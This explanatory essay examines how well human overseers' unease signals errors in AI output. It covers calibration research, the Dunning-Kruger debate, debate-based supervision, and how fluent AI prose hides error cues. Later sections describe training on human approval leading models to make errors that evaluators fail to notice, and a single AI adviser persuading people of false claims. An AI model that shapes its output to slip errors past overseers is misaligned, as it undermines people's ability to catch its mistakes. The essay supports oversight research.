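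Now suppose the manager reads 200 notes about such patients, half of them correct and half wrong. They accept all 200 because they don't feel qualified to overrule the system, but they are uneasy about 40 of the correct notes and 10 of the wrong ones. If they send those 50 notes to a doctor, the doctor will find 10 errors. Fifty notes chosen at random would have contained about 25, so relying on the manager's unease makes the check less than half as effective. The other 90 errors are among the notes that seemed fine to the manager.

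In this case the manager would do better to send the doctor the notes that caused no unease, since 60% of those are wrong. But the everyday rule is right about many other test results, and for those, sending the notes that caused no unease would keep the errors from the doctor. The feeling misleads the manager because they lack medical knowledge, and they would need that knowledge to tell when to do the opposite of what the feeling suggests.

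## Do people who know less also know less about their own errors?

A hospital manager, a medical student and a specialist who check the same AI-written note will miss different errors, and they may also differ in how well they sense which errors they have missed. The manager's limited medical knowledge might make their unease less informative, or it might only make them wrong more often. Most research on this question is about people's confidence in their own answers, so it applies more directly to an overseer's unease about their own verdict than to unease about the AI's output.

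### The hard-easy effect

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied this question in the 1970s. In their experiments, people chose between two answers and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two almost impossible tasks. Participants had to say whether European or Asian children had drawn small sketches, and whether a share price would be up or down three weeks after the end of a chart. They were right 53% of the time about the sketches and 47% of the time about the share prices, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and their confidence did not appear to track their accuracy.

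In another experiment, a little knowledge made people more accurate and much better calibrated. Two groups studied ten samples of handwriting, then judged whether Europeans or Americans had written ten more. The group whose practice samples were correctly labeled got 71% of the new samples right, while the group whose practice samples had no labels got 51% right.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then gave general-knowledge questions to 50 graduate students in psychology and compared those who did best with those who did worst. On the hard questions, the best students were right 69% of the time and on average 71% confident. The worst students got many more wrong but were almost as confident, at 68%. But on the easy questions, the worst students were right 85% of the time and 82% confident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and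 somewhat underconfident on easy ones, and the change comes at about 75% correct.

People do notice difficulty. Across 16 of these experiments, average confidence and average accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.91. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Participants adjusted their confidence less than half as far as they should have.

Part of the effect comes from the method. Someone who is guessing cannot be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%, so every departure from 50% counts as overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also used the same answers to identify the worst students and to measure their overconfidence, so some of those students may only have been unlucky. They tested whether their way of sorting the questions had created the effect by giving separate hard and easy tests to new groups, and the results were essentially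 the same. They did not run a similar check on how they had sorted the students.

Calibration can also improve without any gain in knowledge. Lichtenstein and colleagues review a study in which people judged personality-test profiles. One group trained for accuracy, which rose from 67% to 73% while confidence stayed at 78%. Another trained for calibration, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups became better calibrated, but these averages do not show whether anyone got better at telling their wrong judgments from their right ones.

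### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who do badly at a task are also bad at noticing their errors, because the knowledge they need to produce a right answer is also what they need to recognise one. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they ranked among their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

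In one of the experiments, students judged other people's work, as overseers do, by grading grammar tests their peers had taken. Those who had done badly on the test themselves were worse at telling good tests from bad ones, and seeing better work did not lead them to lower their opinion of their own work. In another experiment, a short lesson in logic led weak students to rank themselves lower, even though it had improved their logic.

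Critics object that the main result could appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability. The bottom quarter of any group is at about the 12th percentile on average, so only the students' estimate of 62 needs explaining. They might have guessed that high because most people think they are better than average and people's estimates are only loosely related to their scores. Suppose that everyone uses the same rule, starting from the 65th percentile and adjusting up or down by a fifth of the distance between their true rank and the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter will then place itself at about the 57th percentile, 45 points too high, and the top quarter at about the 72nd, 15 points too low, so weak students will look much less self-aware.

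Low scorers' tendency to overestimate their ability is partly due to regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other. Luck adds to the effect, because the bottom quarter on any test includes some people who had a bad day and may have judged their usual ability reasonably well.

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for two patterns that these facts could not explain. If less able people have less insight into their own ability, their estimates should be more scattered, and the link between estimate and score should be weaker at the bottom of the range than at the top. They asked 929 people to estimate their own intelligence, gave them a reasoning test, and found neither pattern.

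Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) reached a different conclusion by modelling how people might estimate their own performance. In their model, a person starts with a belief about their ability and revises it according to how many questions they think they got right. This produces something like the Dunning-Kruger pattern even if everyone is equally good at telling which of their answers are right. But when the researchers tested thousands of people on grammar and logic, a version in which weaker performers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones fitted the data better.

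Robert McIntosh and colleagues (2022) measured that ability more directly in *Skill and self-knowledge*, using pattern-completion puzzles. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in people who were bad at the puzzles. But metacognitive efficiency, which measures insight after allowing for skill, was unrelated to performance, so poor performers were no worse at using the information they had. They were also, appropriately, less confident than good performers. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the classic Dunning-Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from the test scores themselves, not from differences in insight.

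These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Gignac and Zajenkowski studied a single overall estimate, which is little evidence of whether people can sense their individual mistakes. The other two studies both suggest that less skilled people are worse at sensing them. McIntosh and colleagues' result also fits the standard model of confidence, in which weaker evidence makes both people's answers and their doubts about them less accurate. People who know less do seem worse at telling which of their answers are wrong, but probably because they have less to go on rather than because they are bad at monitoring themselves.

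### Overall estimates and single answers

Suppose two reviewers each get 70 of 100 verdicts right and feel uneasy about 20. The first thinks they got 90 right, but 15 of the 20 verdicts they felt uneasy about are wrong. The second correctly estimates 70, but only six of their 20 are wrong, which is what chance would produce. The first reviewer overestimates their own accuracy, but their unease is much more useful for finding errors.

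How well people choose which outputs to recheck depends on how well they sense individual errors. Overestimating their overall ability in a subject causes a different problem, because they may not ask for help or may dismiss a justified doubt. But correcting the overestimate would not tell them which outputs are wrong.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong. Both groups' confidence also had similarly low resolution, meaning that the share of right answers at each confidence level differed little from the overall share.

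Similar resolution may not mean similar insight, because the highest possible resolution depends on accuracy. If a share p of answers is right, resolution cannot exceed p(1 − p). The limit is 0.24 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 0.16 for someone who is right 80% of the time. If the experts got more answers right, an equal score could therefore reflect better insight. This would not explain why they were so confident when they were wrong, though. Perhaps the mistakes experts still make after years of study mostly fit what they already believe.

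Expertise may not give people any insight into their own errors beyond what comes from getting more answers right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right. They had presumably thought much more about psychology, but they were no better calibrated on it.

### When there is nothing to conflict with

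Research on reasoning suggests that people often doubt an answer because it conflicts with something they know, even if they cannot say what. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge cannot have this reaction. Suppose a mathematics teacher is checking an AI-written history quiz. One question is "In which US state did the forty-niners search for oil?", and the answer given is California. The forty-niners did go to California, but they were looking for gold. If the teacher has only a vague idea that they went west, the question and answer will look fine.

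The knowledge that causes a conflict can be quite rough. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognised false answers from AI. Just over half of the useful comments described a direct impression, most often that an answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. The rest described some kind of checking. One student wrote that an answer can look far from what one expects "even though you don't know how to solve it". An engineering student might well know that a current should be a few milliamps without being able to analyse the circuit. But Shoufan and Esmaeil did not check whether the students' impressions were right, and two students said they could not identify false answers at all.

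People can also feel uneasy because they notice that they don't know something. In the trivia experiment by Beucler and colleagues, people were much less confident when they answered an ordinary question wrongly than when they missed a swapped name, perhaps because some had searched their memory for the answer and found nothing. An overseer who reads a finished answer doesn't need to search their memory, so they may not discover that they couldn't have answered the question themselves.

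### Errors that people know enough to catch

People don't always use the knowledge they have, as the question about Moses and the ark shows. This Moses illusion depends a great deal on how close the wrong name is to the right one, and people are much less likely to be fooled when the question mentions Nixon instead. Beucler and colleagues describe an explanation by the psychologists Heekyeong Park and Lynne Reder, who think people check only whether a sentence roughly fits what they remember. Moses is a man from the Old Testament, so he fits well enough. An AI error might go unnoticed in the same way if it named the wrong drug from the right class or the wrong judge from the right court.

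Experts are less prone to the Moses illusion but not immune to it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, some of which contained a false assumption, and told them to watch for errors. Students caught more errors in their own field than in the other. But they still missed some there, even when the researchers bolded and underlined the errors, so they probably didn't skip over the words.

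This result supports the idea that missing knowledge makes errors harder to notice, since each group served as the non-experts for the other group's subject. It also limits how much an employer can expect from hiring specialists, who know what an error contradicts but may not think of it while reading. Cantor and Marsh counted the errors that students caught but did not measure their unease, so we don't know whether the experts felt any doubt about the errors they missed.

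How often errors occur also matters. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people caught more errors when errors were more common. They may have read more carefully, or they may have become more willing to object to anything odd, in which case they would also have rejected more sound questions. An overseer of a very accurate model would rarely see an error, and so would be more likely to miss one. Missing errors may also weaken the knowledge an overseer needs. Bottoms and colleagues found that reading distorted questions made people less accurate on later questions about the same facts. In Cantor and Marsh's study, experts were less likely to repeat errors from their own field afterwards.

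People who catch this kind of error often do so quickly and confidently. In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, participants who gave the right answer after reflection had already given it within five seconds almost half the time. Those who spotted a swap at once were 94% confident, slightly more than people who correctly answered an ordinary question. In a second experiment with a four-second limit and a harder memory task, participants caught only 13% of the swaps at first but 34% after reflection. More time can therefore help readers use knowledge that does not come to mind immediately, although participants still missed most of the swaps.

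On the questions that fooled the most participants, those who missed the swap had weaker doubts, but those who caught it were also less confident. An overseer who correctly objects to a very plausible error may therefore feel less sure than a colleague who accepts the output. If they settled the disagreement by going with whoever was more confident, they could easily choose the wrong verdict.

### Non-experts judging a debate between AIs

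Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

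Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific claims, only one of which was true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 before choosing and rating again. Another group questioned a single copy, which argued for one of the claims whether or not that claim was true.

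Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, and average confidence rose from 58 to 68. After debate, 21% of participants changed from the false claim to the true one, and 4% did the reverse. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, but confidence rose from 57 to 73. The adviser changed people's minds about as often for the worse (22% of participants) as for the better (20%).

The published results also show how confident people were when they began with the wrong general belief. The first row of the table combines all the groups in the experiment, and the other two cover the groups that read a debate or questioned one adviser.

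| | Right general belief: accuracy | Right general belief: confidence | Wrong general belief: accuracy | Wrong general belief: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 65% | 59 | 30% | 57 |
| After debate | 70% | 66 | 44% | 70 |
| After one adviser | 58% | 73 | 34% | 74 |

Before any help, participants with the wrong general belief chose the true claim less than half as often as the others, but their confidence was only two points lower. This is close to what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found for their best and worst students on hard questions. The last two rows come from small groups, so the differences of a few points in confidence may be due to chance.

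Confidence carried some information about accuracy after the debate. Carro and colleagues pooled participants who had read a debate with others who had also taken part in a discussion, and 61% of their judgments were right. Keeping only the judgments with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74%. A cut-off of 85 raised it slightly, to 75%, but left 28% of the judgments. These figures imply that judgments below 85 were right about 56% of the time and that AUROC2 at that cut-off is about 0.58. AUROC2 would probably be somewhat higher if it were calculated using the whole confidence scale.

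Each participant judged only one specific claim after the debate, so this result shows that more confident people were right more often, but not whether any one person was less confident when wrong. Carro and colleagues do not report the same test for confidence before the debate or after questioning one adviser. People with right and wrong general beliefs were almost equally confident, which suggests that confidence might have been a poor guide to accuracy in both cases.

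Debate may help non-experts by giving them facts that conflict with a false claim. In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one copy of the model argued that the United States had concluded supersonic passenger flight was not viable. The other pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. A participant who had never heard of Concorde now had a reason to doubt the claim, but that reason was a stated objection rather than vague unease. The copy arguing for the false claim could also make the true one seem doubtful.

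Talking to other non-experts did not have the same benefit. After reading the debate, some participants discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63% to 62%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussion seems to have removed some of their doubts without correcting their errors.

An earlier experiment suggests that people do better when it is obvious what they don't know. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 served as debater and adviser. Judges were fairly well calibrated after debates overall, but overconfident when they felt very sure.

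These judges knew they had not read the story, and in 91% of debates their starting estimate was between 45% and 55%. Many of Carro and colleagues' participants instead held a mistaken belief about the subject, which gave them an answer and no obvious reason to doubt it. The judges in the earlier experiment also learned the right answer after every debate and competed for a score that rewarded honest probabilities. Most overseers have neither this feedback nor this incentive. Even so, in a third of their mistakes the judges had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before either debater could challenge their latest reasoning.

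## Can an AI's way of writing keep the feeling from arising?

An overseer who knows little about a subject can still notice how someone writes about it. A student who doesn't understand photosynthesis may describe it vaguely, misuse a technical term or skip a step, and the teacher may sense trouble before finding a factual mistake. But a language model's wrong explanation of photosynthesis can read as smoothly as its correct ones, so an overseer who relies on the same signs may not sense that anything is off.

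### Clumsiness as a sign of error

People also reveal their uncertainty when they speak. *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* describes earlier research which found that people say "uh" and "um" more when they are unsure of an answer. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played listeners recordings of people answering general-knowledge questions. Listeners thought a speaker was less likely to know the answer if it came after a long pause or with rising intonation, so they could doubt an answer without knowing anything about its subject.

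AI can make signs of this kind misleading. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed research papers posted online before peer review. Among papers with no sign of AI assistance, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who found sophisticated prose reassuring would therefore have been misled about the AI-assisted papers.

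The study doesn't prove that AI caused the reversal. Software identified the AI-assisted papers from word patterns in their abstracts, an imperfect method. Authors with weaker research may also have used AI more. The data end in June 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models write.

How much an overseer loses when style stops being informative depends on what else they know. In signal detection theory, the combined d′ of two independent sources of evidence is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clumsy writing gives any reader a d′ of 1, while knowledge of the subject gives a specialist a d′ of 2 and a novice a d′ of 0.3. If half of the outputs are wrong and the overseer has no bias toward judging them right or wrong, the standard model of confidence predicts the following.

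| | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy without style | AUROC2 with both cues | AUROC2 without style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 87% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Novice | 70% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Uniformly polished prose would hardly affect specialist overseers, but it would leave novices, who already have the least to go on, with little more than guesswork.

### Length, finish and tone

Fluency can make people confident in their own answers, and it may also make them confident in a machine's. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They tended to give higher scores to answers that were long or had many references, even when the references were poor. One evaluator criticised an answer as too brief although the researchers considered it complete.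 In the last round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that an overall "feeling" determined the scores more than the criteria did. If so, the evaluators had a feeling about each answer, but it was largely a response to the answer's form. This evidence is weak because the evaluators belonged to the research team, the study did not measure what share of errors they missed, and nobody compared polished and plain versions of the same answer.

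People may also check finished-looking work less. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. When Claude had produced something like a document or an app, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share in which they questioned its reasoning was 3.1 points lower. But users may have tested the work outside the conversation, and facts may matter less when someone is designing a web page.

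*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about tone. In its experiment, each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured situation. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("perhaps"), neutral or confident ("without doubt"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones.

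These percentages seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because their average of about 46% is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to object to any explanation, rather than worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, though either effect would let more errors through.

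Apparent completeness was probably a bigger problem than tone. Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of sound explanations, so d′ was about 1.5, 1.4 and 0.7 for the three kinds of error. A missing step leaves nothing odd on the page for readers to notice, though some may have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common fault in a separate check of explanations from six models.

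Park and colleagues asked participants how far they would trust the system, and their answers give a rough way to look for doubt about missed errors. People who missed an error gave an average of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 among everyone who read a sound explanation. But the second group included people who wrongly reported an error. If they trusted the system as little as people who correctly reported one (1.99), those who correctly reported no error must have averaged about 3.5. That is roughly a third of a point higher than the average for people who missed an error, a difference that may reflect slight unease about the missed errors.

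*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found an even smaller difference in perceived accuracy between correct and incorrect answers. Participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, which came with various indicators of the chatbot's confidence. Correct answers scored 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants' trust fell by 1.42 points when they learned that an answer was wrong, so they did care about errors but had noticed very little beforehand.

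A false answer can also feel right because it matches what people already believe, so an AI's style may not be the reason the feeling doesn't arise. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants were more confident in their own answers when the AI assistant was wrong than when it was right (5.10 against 4.82), and spent about eight seconds less on each question. The study suggests that their intuitions about these questions may have been wrong to begin with, in which case plainer prose would not have helped them.

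A confident tone does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected AI judgments that confidently accused someone. A confident tone may therefore make people uneasy about a correct output.

### Synthetic voices

Developers can also add signs of human uncertainty on purpose. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short recordings of scam phone calls. Software voiced eight of them, and people read the same scripts for the other eight. The scripts included "um", "uh" and short pauses, which listeners often took as evidence that the speaker was human.

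Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The listeners' d′, a measure of how well they could tell the sources apart, was about zero. Yet for every recording, the most common confidence rating was "somewhat" or "very" confident.

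This small study tested whether people could recognise AI speech, not whether they could sense errors. Recognising a synthetic voice doesn't show whether its information is correct. The result matters here because hesitation is evidence of what a speaker knows only if uncertainty causes it. An "um" written into a script doesn't come from uncertainty, and a hesitant AI voice could make listeners doubt a correct answer without reason.

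### Selection by approval

Even if nobody tries to hide errors, discarding the outputs that bother people leaves behind the errors that don't. In the earlier example of 1,000 accepted outputs, discarding the 130 that made the overseer uneasy would remove 40 of the 100 errors. The error rate would fall from 10% to 6.9%, but none of the 60 remaining errors would be in outputs that made the overseer uneasy.

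Training on human approval applies this kind of selection repeatedly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then use those predictions to adjust the first model. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in GPT-4o's training similarly rewarded whatever users liked.

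Suppose each round of training halves the rate of the model's outputs that make people uneasy, both correct and incorrect ones, while the error rate among all other outputs stays the same. After three rounds, the figures would be as follows.

| | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cause unease, per 1,000 | 130 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs, per 1,000 | 100 | 73 |
| Share of uneasy cases that are wrong | 31% | 31% |
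| Share of wrong outputs that cause unease | 40% | 7% |
| AUROC2 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The overseer's hunches would be right as often as before, so anyone who checked only the outputs that felt wrong would see no decline. But the hunches would now flag 7% of the errors instead of 40%. The model would also be more accurate, so the overseer might take a lack of unease as a good sign.

Real training could turn out better or worse than this. Human raters also reject errors they can name, and training may reduce errors that nobody notices. But it could also teach a model to make the same mistakes less noticeably. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that when scores on a stand-in such as approval improve, what developers actually want can improve, stagnate or decline, and that researchers should measure which occurs. Rewarding a result that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests, does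 not select for what pleases people in the same way.

Some evidence supports the harmful outcome. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made human evaluators accept more of its wrong answers. Models and training methods have changed since then, so the size of that effect is a poor guide to current systems.

Checks before a launch can have a similar effect. If a company fixes every fault that its testers sense, the released model will have only faults that they did not sense. The company should still fix the faults they sense, but it can't then expect the same testers' unease to reveal the rest.

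### Learning new cues from exposure

People who read a lot of AI text can learn to recognise its style. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written each article in a set. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 4% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2. Four people with little such experience labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1. The second group was almost as confident as the first, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

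The experienced readers had received no training or feedback from the researchers. They noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The five readers' majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

Such cues may not last. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles from o1-Pro, a newer model at the time, as AI-written after relying too much on signs of informality. Further training can also remove a model's habits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that detection software flagged 97% of texts produced by ordinary prompting but only 3% of texts from models given further training.

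Recognising that an AI wrote an output would not help an overseer much, because they usually know that already. A model's characteristic words appear in both its right and wrong answers. To sense errors, an overseer would have to learn cues that are more common in the wrong answers.

Some users believe they have learned such cues. An interviewee in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could sometimes tell ChatGPT was wrong from a feeling "that was a weird way to say it". But in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 5% of the users who had encountered hallucinations mentioned detecting them by intuition or common sense, while 58% mentioned poor content. These reports cover only the errors that people noticed, and the interviewee's feeling may often have been wrong.

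People can learn from experience how reliable an assistant is, if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

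Participants who received feedback learned whom to distrust but did not learn how to recognise a false argument. Jones and colleagues found that assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. But a working overseer would have far more than five conversations, and might learn more from them.

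People can also stop relying on a cue that has lost its value. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a freelancing website that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. Before the tool arrived, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards that link weakened by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers seem to have adapted by relying more on applicants' work histories rather than by getting better at reading the letters.

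Overseers might learn faster if someone told them where a system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weaker and less consistent effects across the studies reviewed. The descriptions taught people about the system's weaknesses, and a polished style does not remove that knowledge.

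Having their own judgment to compare with the AI's may help overseers for the same reason. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos they had also rated. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. The area under the curve for their graded agreement was 0.77. These were explicit judgments rather than unease, but a mismatch with one's own rating is a cue that doesn't depend on how well the AI writes.

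## When should an overseer act on the feeling?

Unease can be worth acting on even if most of the outputs that cause it are correct, depending on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

### Weighing a check against a missed error

Suppose a check costs C and always finds an error if there is one, and a missed error causes a loss of L. If the chance of an error is p, leaving the output unchecked costs pL on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or:

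p > C / L

In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, and the chance of an error is 31% when the overseer feels uneasy and 6.9% when they don't. Checking an uneasy case is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 3.3 times as bad as having to do a check. For a calm case, the ratio must be above 14.5. The feeling should therefore affect the decision only when the ratio is between 3.3 and 14.5. Below that range the overseer should check nothing, and above it they should check everything.

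Suppose a check costs $10 and a missed error costs $100. Checking everything costs $10,000, the same as checking nothing and missing every error. Checking only the 130 uneasy cases costs $1,300, plus $6,000 for the 60 errors that remain, or $7,300 in total. If the overseer also reports faint unease, as in the earlier example of graded ratings, they check 290 outputs and miss 35 errors, for a total of $6,400.

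The same rule applies to the Flemish doctors, whose hunches were right about two serious infections and wrong in 44 other cases. Acting on these hunches makes sense if missing an infection is more than 23 times as bad as examining a child further, which it surely is.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only half of them, the loss has to be twice as large to justify the check, so the two thresholds rise to 6.5 and 29.

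### When errors are rare

Now suppose only 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, and the overseer is still uneasy about 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones.

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error if uneasy | 31% | 3.9% |
| Chance of error if calm | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Check uneasy cases if a missed error costs more than | 3.3 checks | 26 checks |
| Check calm cases if a missed error costs more than | 14.5 checks | 150 checks |

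The overseer would be uneasy about 103 outputs in 1,000, not many fewer than the earlier 130, and the feeling might be just as strong. But only four of the 103 would be wrong. The overseer can't tell from the feeling alone that it has become much less likely to be right, so someone needs to estimate the error rate by checking a sample of outputs.

Unease about a very reliable model is therefore usually a false alarm, but that is no reason to ignore it when the stakes are high. A wrong drug dose could easily do enough harm to justify 26 checks, while a mistake in a product description probably would not. People may also give a more reliable model more important work, so each missed error may do more harm as errors become rarer. These figures assume that unease stays equally informative, which may be optimistic if developers have removed the errors that people sense most easily.

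Rare errors are also easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in breast screening. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers when the researchers slipped the cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when half of the cases had cancer.

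In further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect mainly to people's criterion, not to a loss of sensitivity. People who seldom find anything need more evidence before they object. This is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but not if a miss is far worse. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report targets.

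People notice some of these misses straight afterwards. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, the participants caught most of the rare targets they had missed. They had apparently answered "nothing there" too quickly. But when Michael Van Wert and colleagues (2009) tried this with realistic luggage images, people still missed many rare targets. An overseer should probably be able to take back an acceptance, but this would help only with errors they can recognise.

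### Does unease justify doubt?

To apply the decision rule, an overseer needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong when a case feels off. An overseer who has never kept a record of such cases doesn't have that estimate, and philosophers disagree about whether a feeling with no known basis can still justify doubt.

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. An overseer whose unease reliably picks out errors could then be justified in doubting an output without knowing what caused the feeling. The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that the reliability of such feelings depends partly on the feedback people have received, so the same unease might justify doubt in one overseer but not in another.

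A feeling may justify a decision even though it responds to cues such as fluency and not to the content of what a person is judging. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic Feelings, Epistemic Emotions*, describe an explanation by the philosopher Jérôme Dokic, who uses examples from perception. Dokic argues that people normally feel certain when they have a margin for error, meaning that they would not make a mistake about a slightly different case, and uncertain when they lack that margin. If unease about an output works the same way, it is a sign that overseers could easily have been wrong, which is a good reason to look again even when they happen to be right.

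Evidentialism, the main rival to reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. In *Metacognition As Evidence for Evidentialism*, Frise (2018) counts feelings as part of that evidence. Someone asked to name the first postmaster general of the United States thinks of Benjamin Franklin and feels that they know the answer. The best explanation they have for the feeling is that they once learned the answer, so the feeling supports it even if they never work this out. Frise objects that Proust's argument assumes from the start that only reliable feelings can justify a belief.

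Frise's reasoning about memory could also apply to oversight. An overseer's unease would be a reason to doubt an output if a fault in the output were part of the best explanation for the unease. That may be the case when a rested specialist reads familiar material. If the overseer is tired, dislikes the model's tone or doesn't know the notation, that could explain the unease at least as well.

Some philosophers also require that people have access to whatever justifies their beliefs. Silva (2022), in *Epistemic Emotions Justified*, notes that this requirement makes it hard for a feeling of certainty to justify a belief, since people cannot easily tell what determines whether the feeling is justified. Christopher Hookway, whom Silva discusses, thinks that people can properly trust such feelings without first justifying that trust, as long as they identify with the feelings. Silva finds this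 too hasty, and adds that a feeling can lose its justification. People who realise that an answer feels certain only because it is familiar may no longer be entitled to rely on the feeling. Similarly, overseers who notice that they feel uneasy whenever a report uses an unusual layout should discount the feeling in those cases.

A track record would settle most of this dispute in practice. Reliabilists could use it as evidence that the feeling is reliable, and their critics could accept it as a reason the overseer can state. A track record matters more in oversight than in private thought because other people have to decide whether to act on the overseer's doubt. Without one, unease seems enough to justify a quick second look but not a long investigation.

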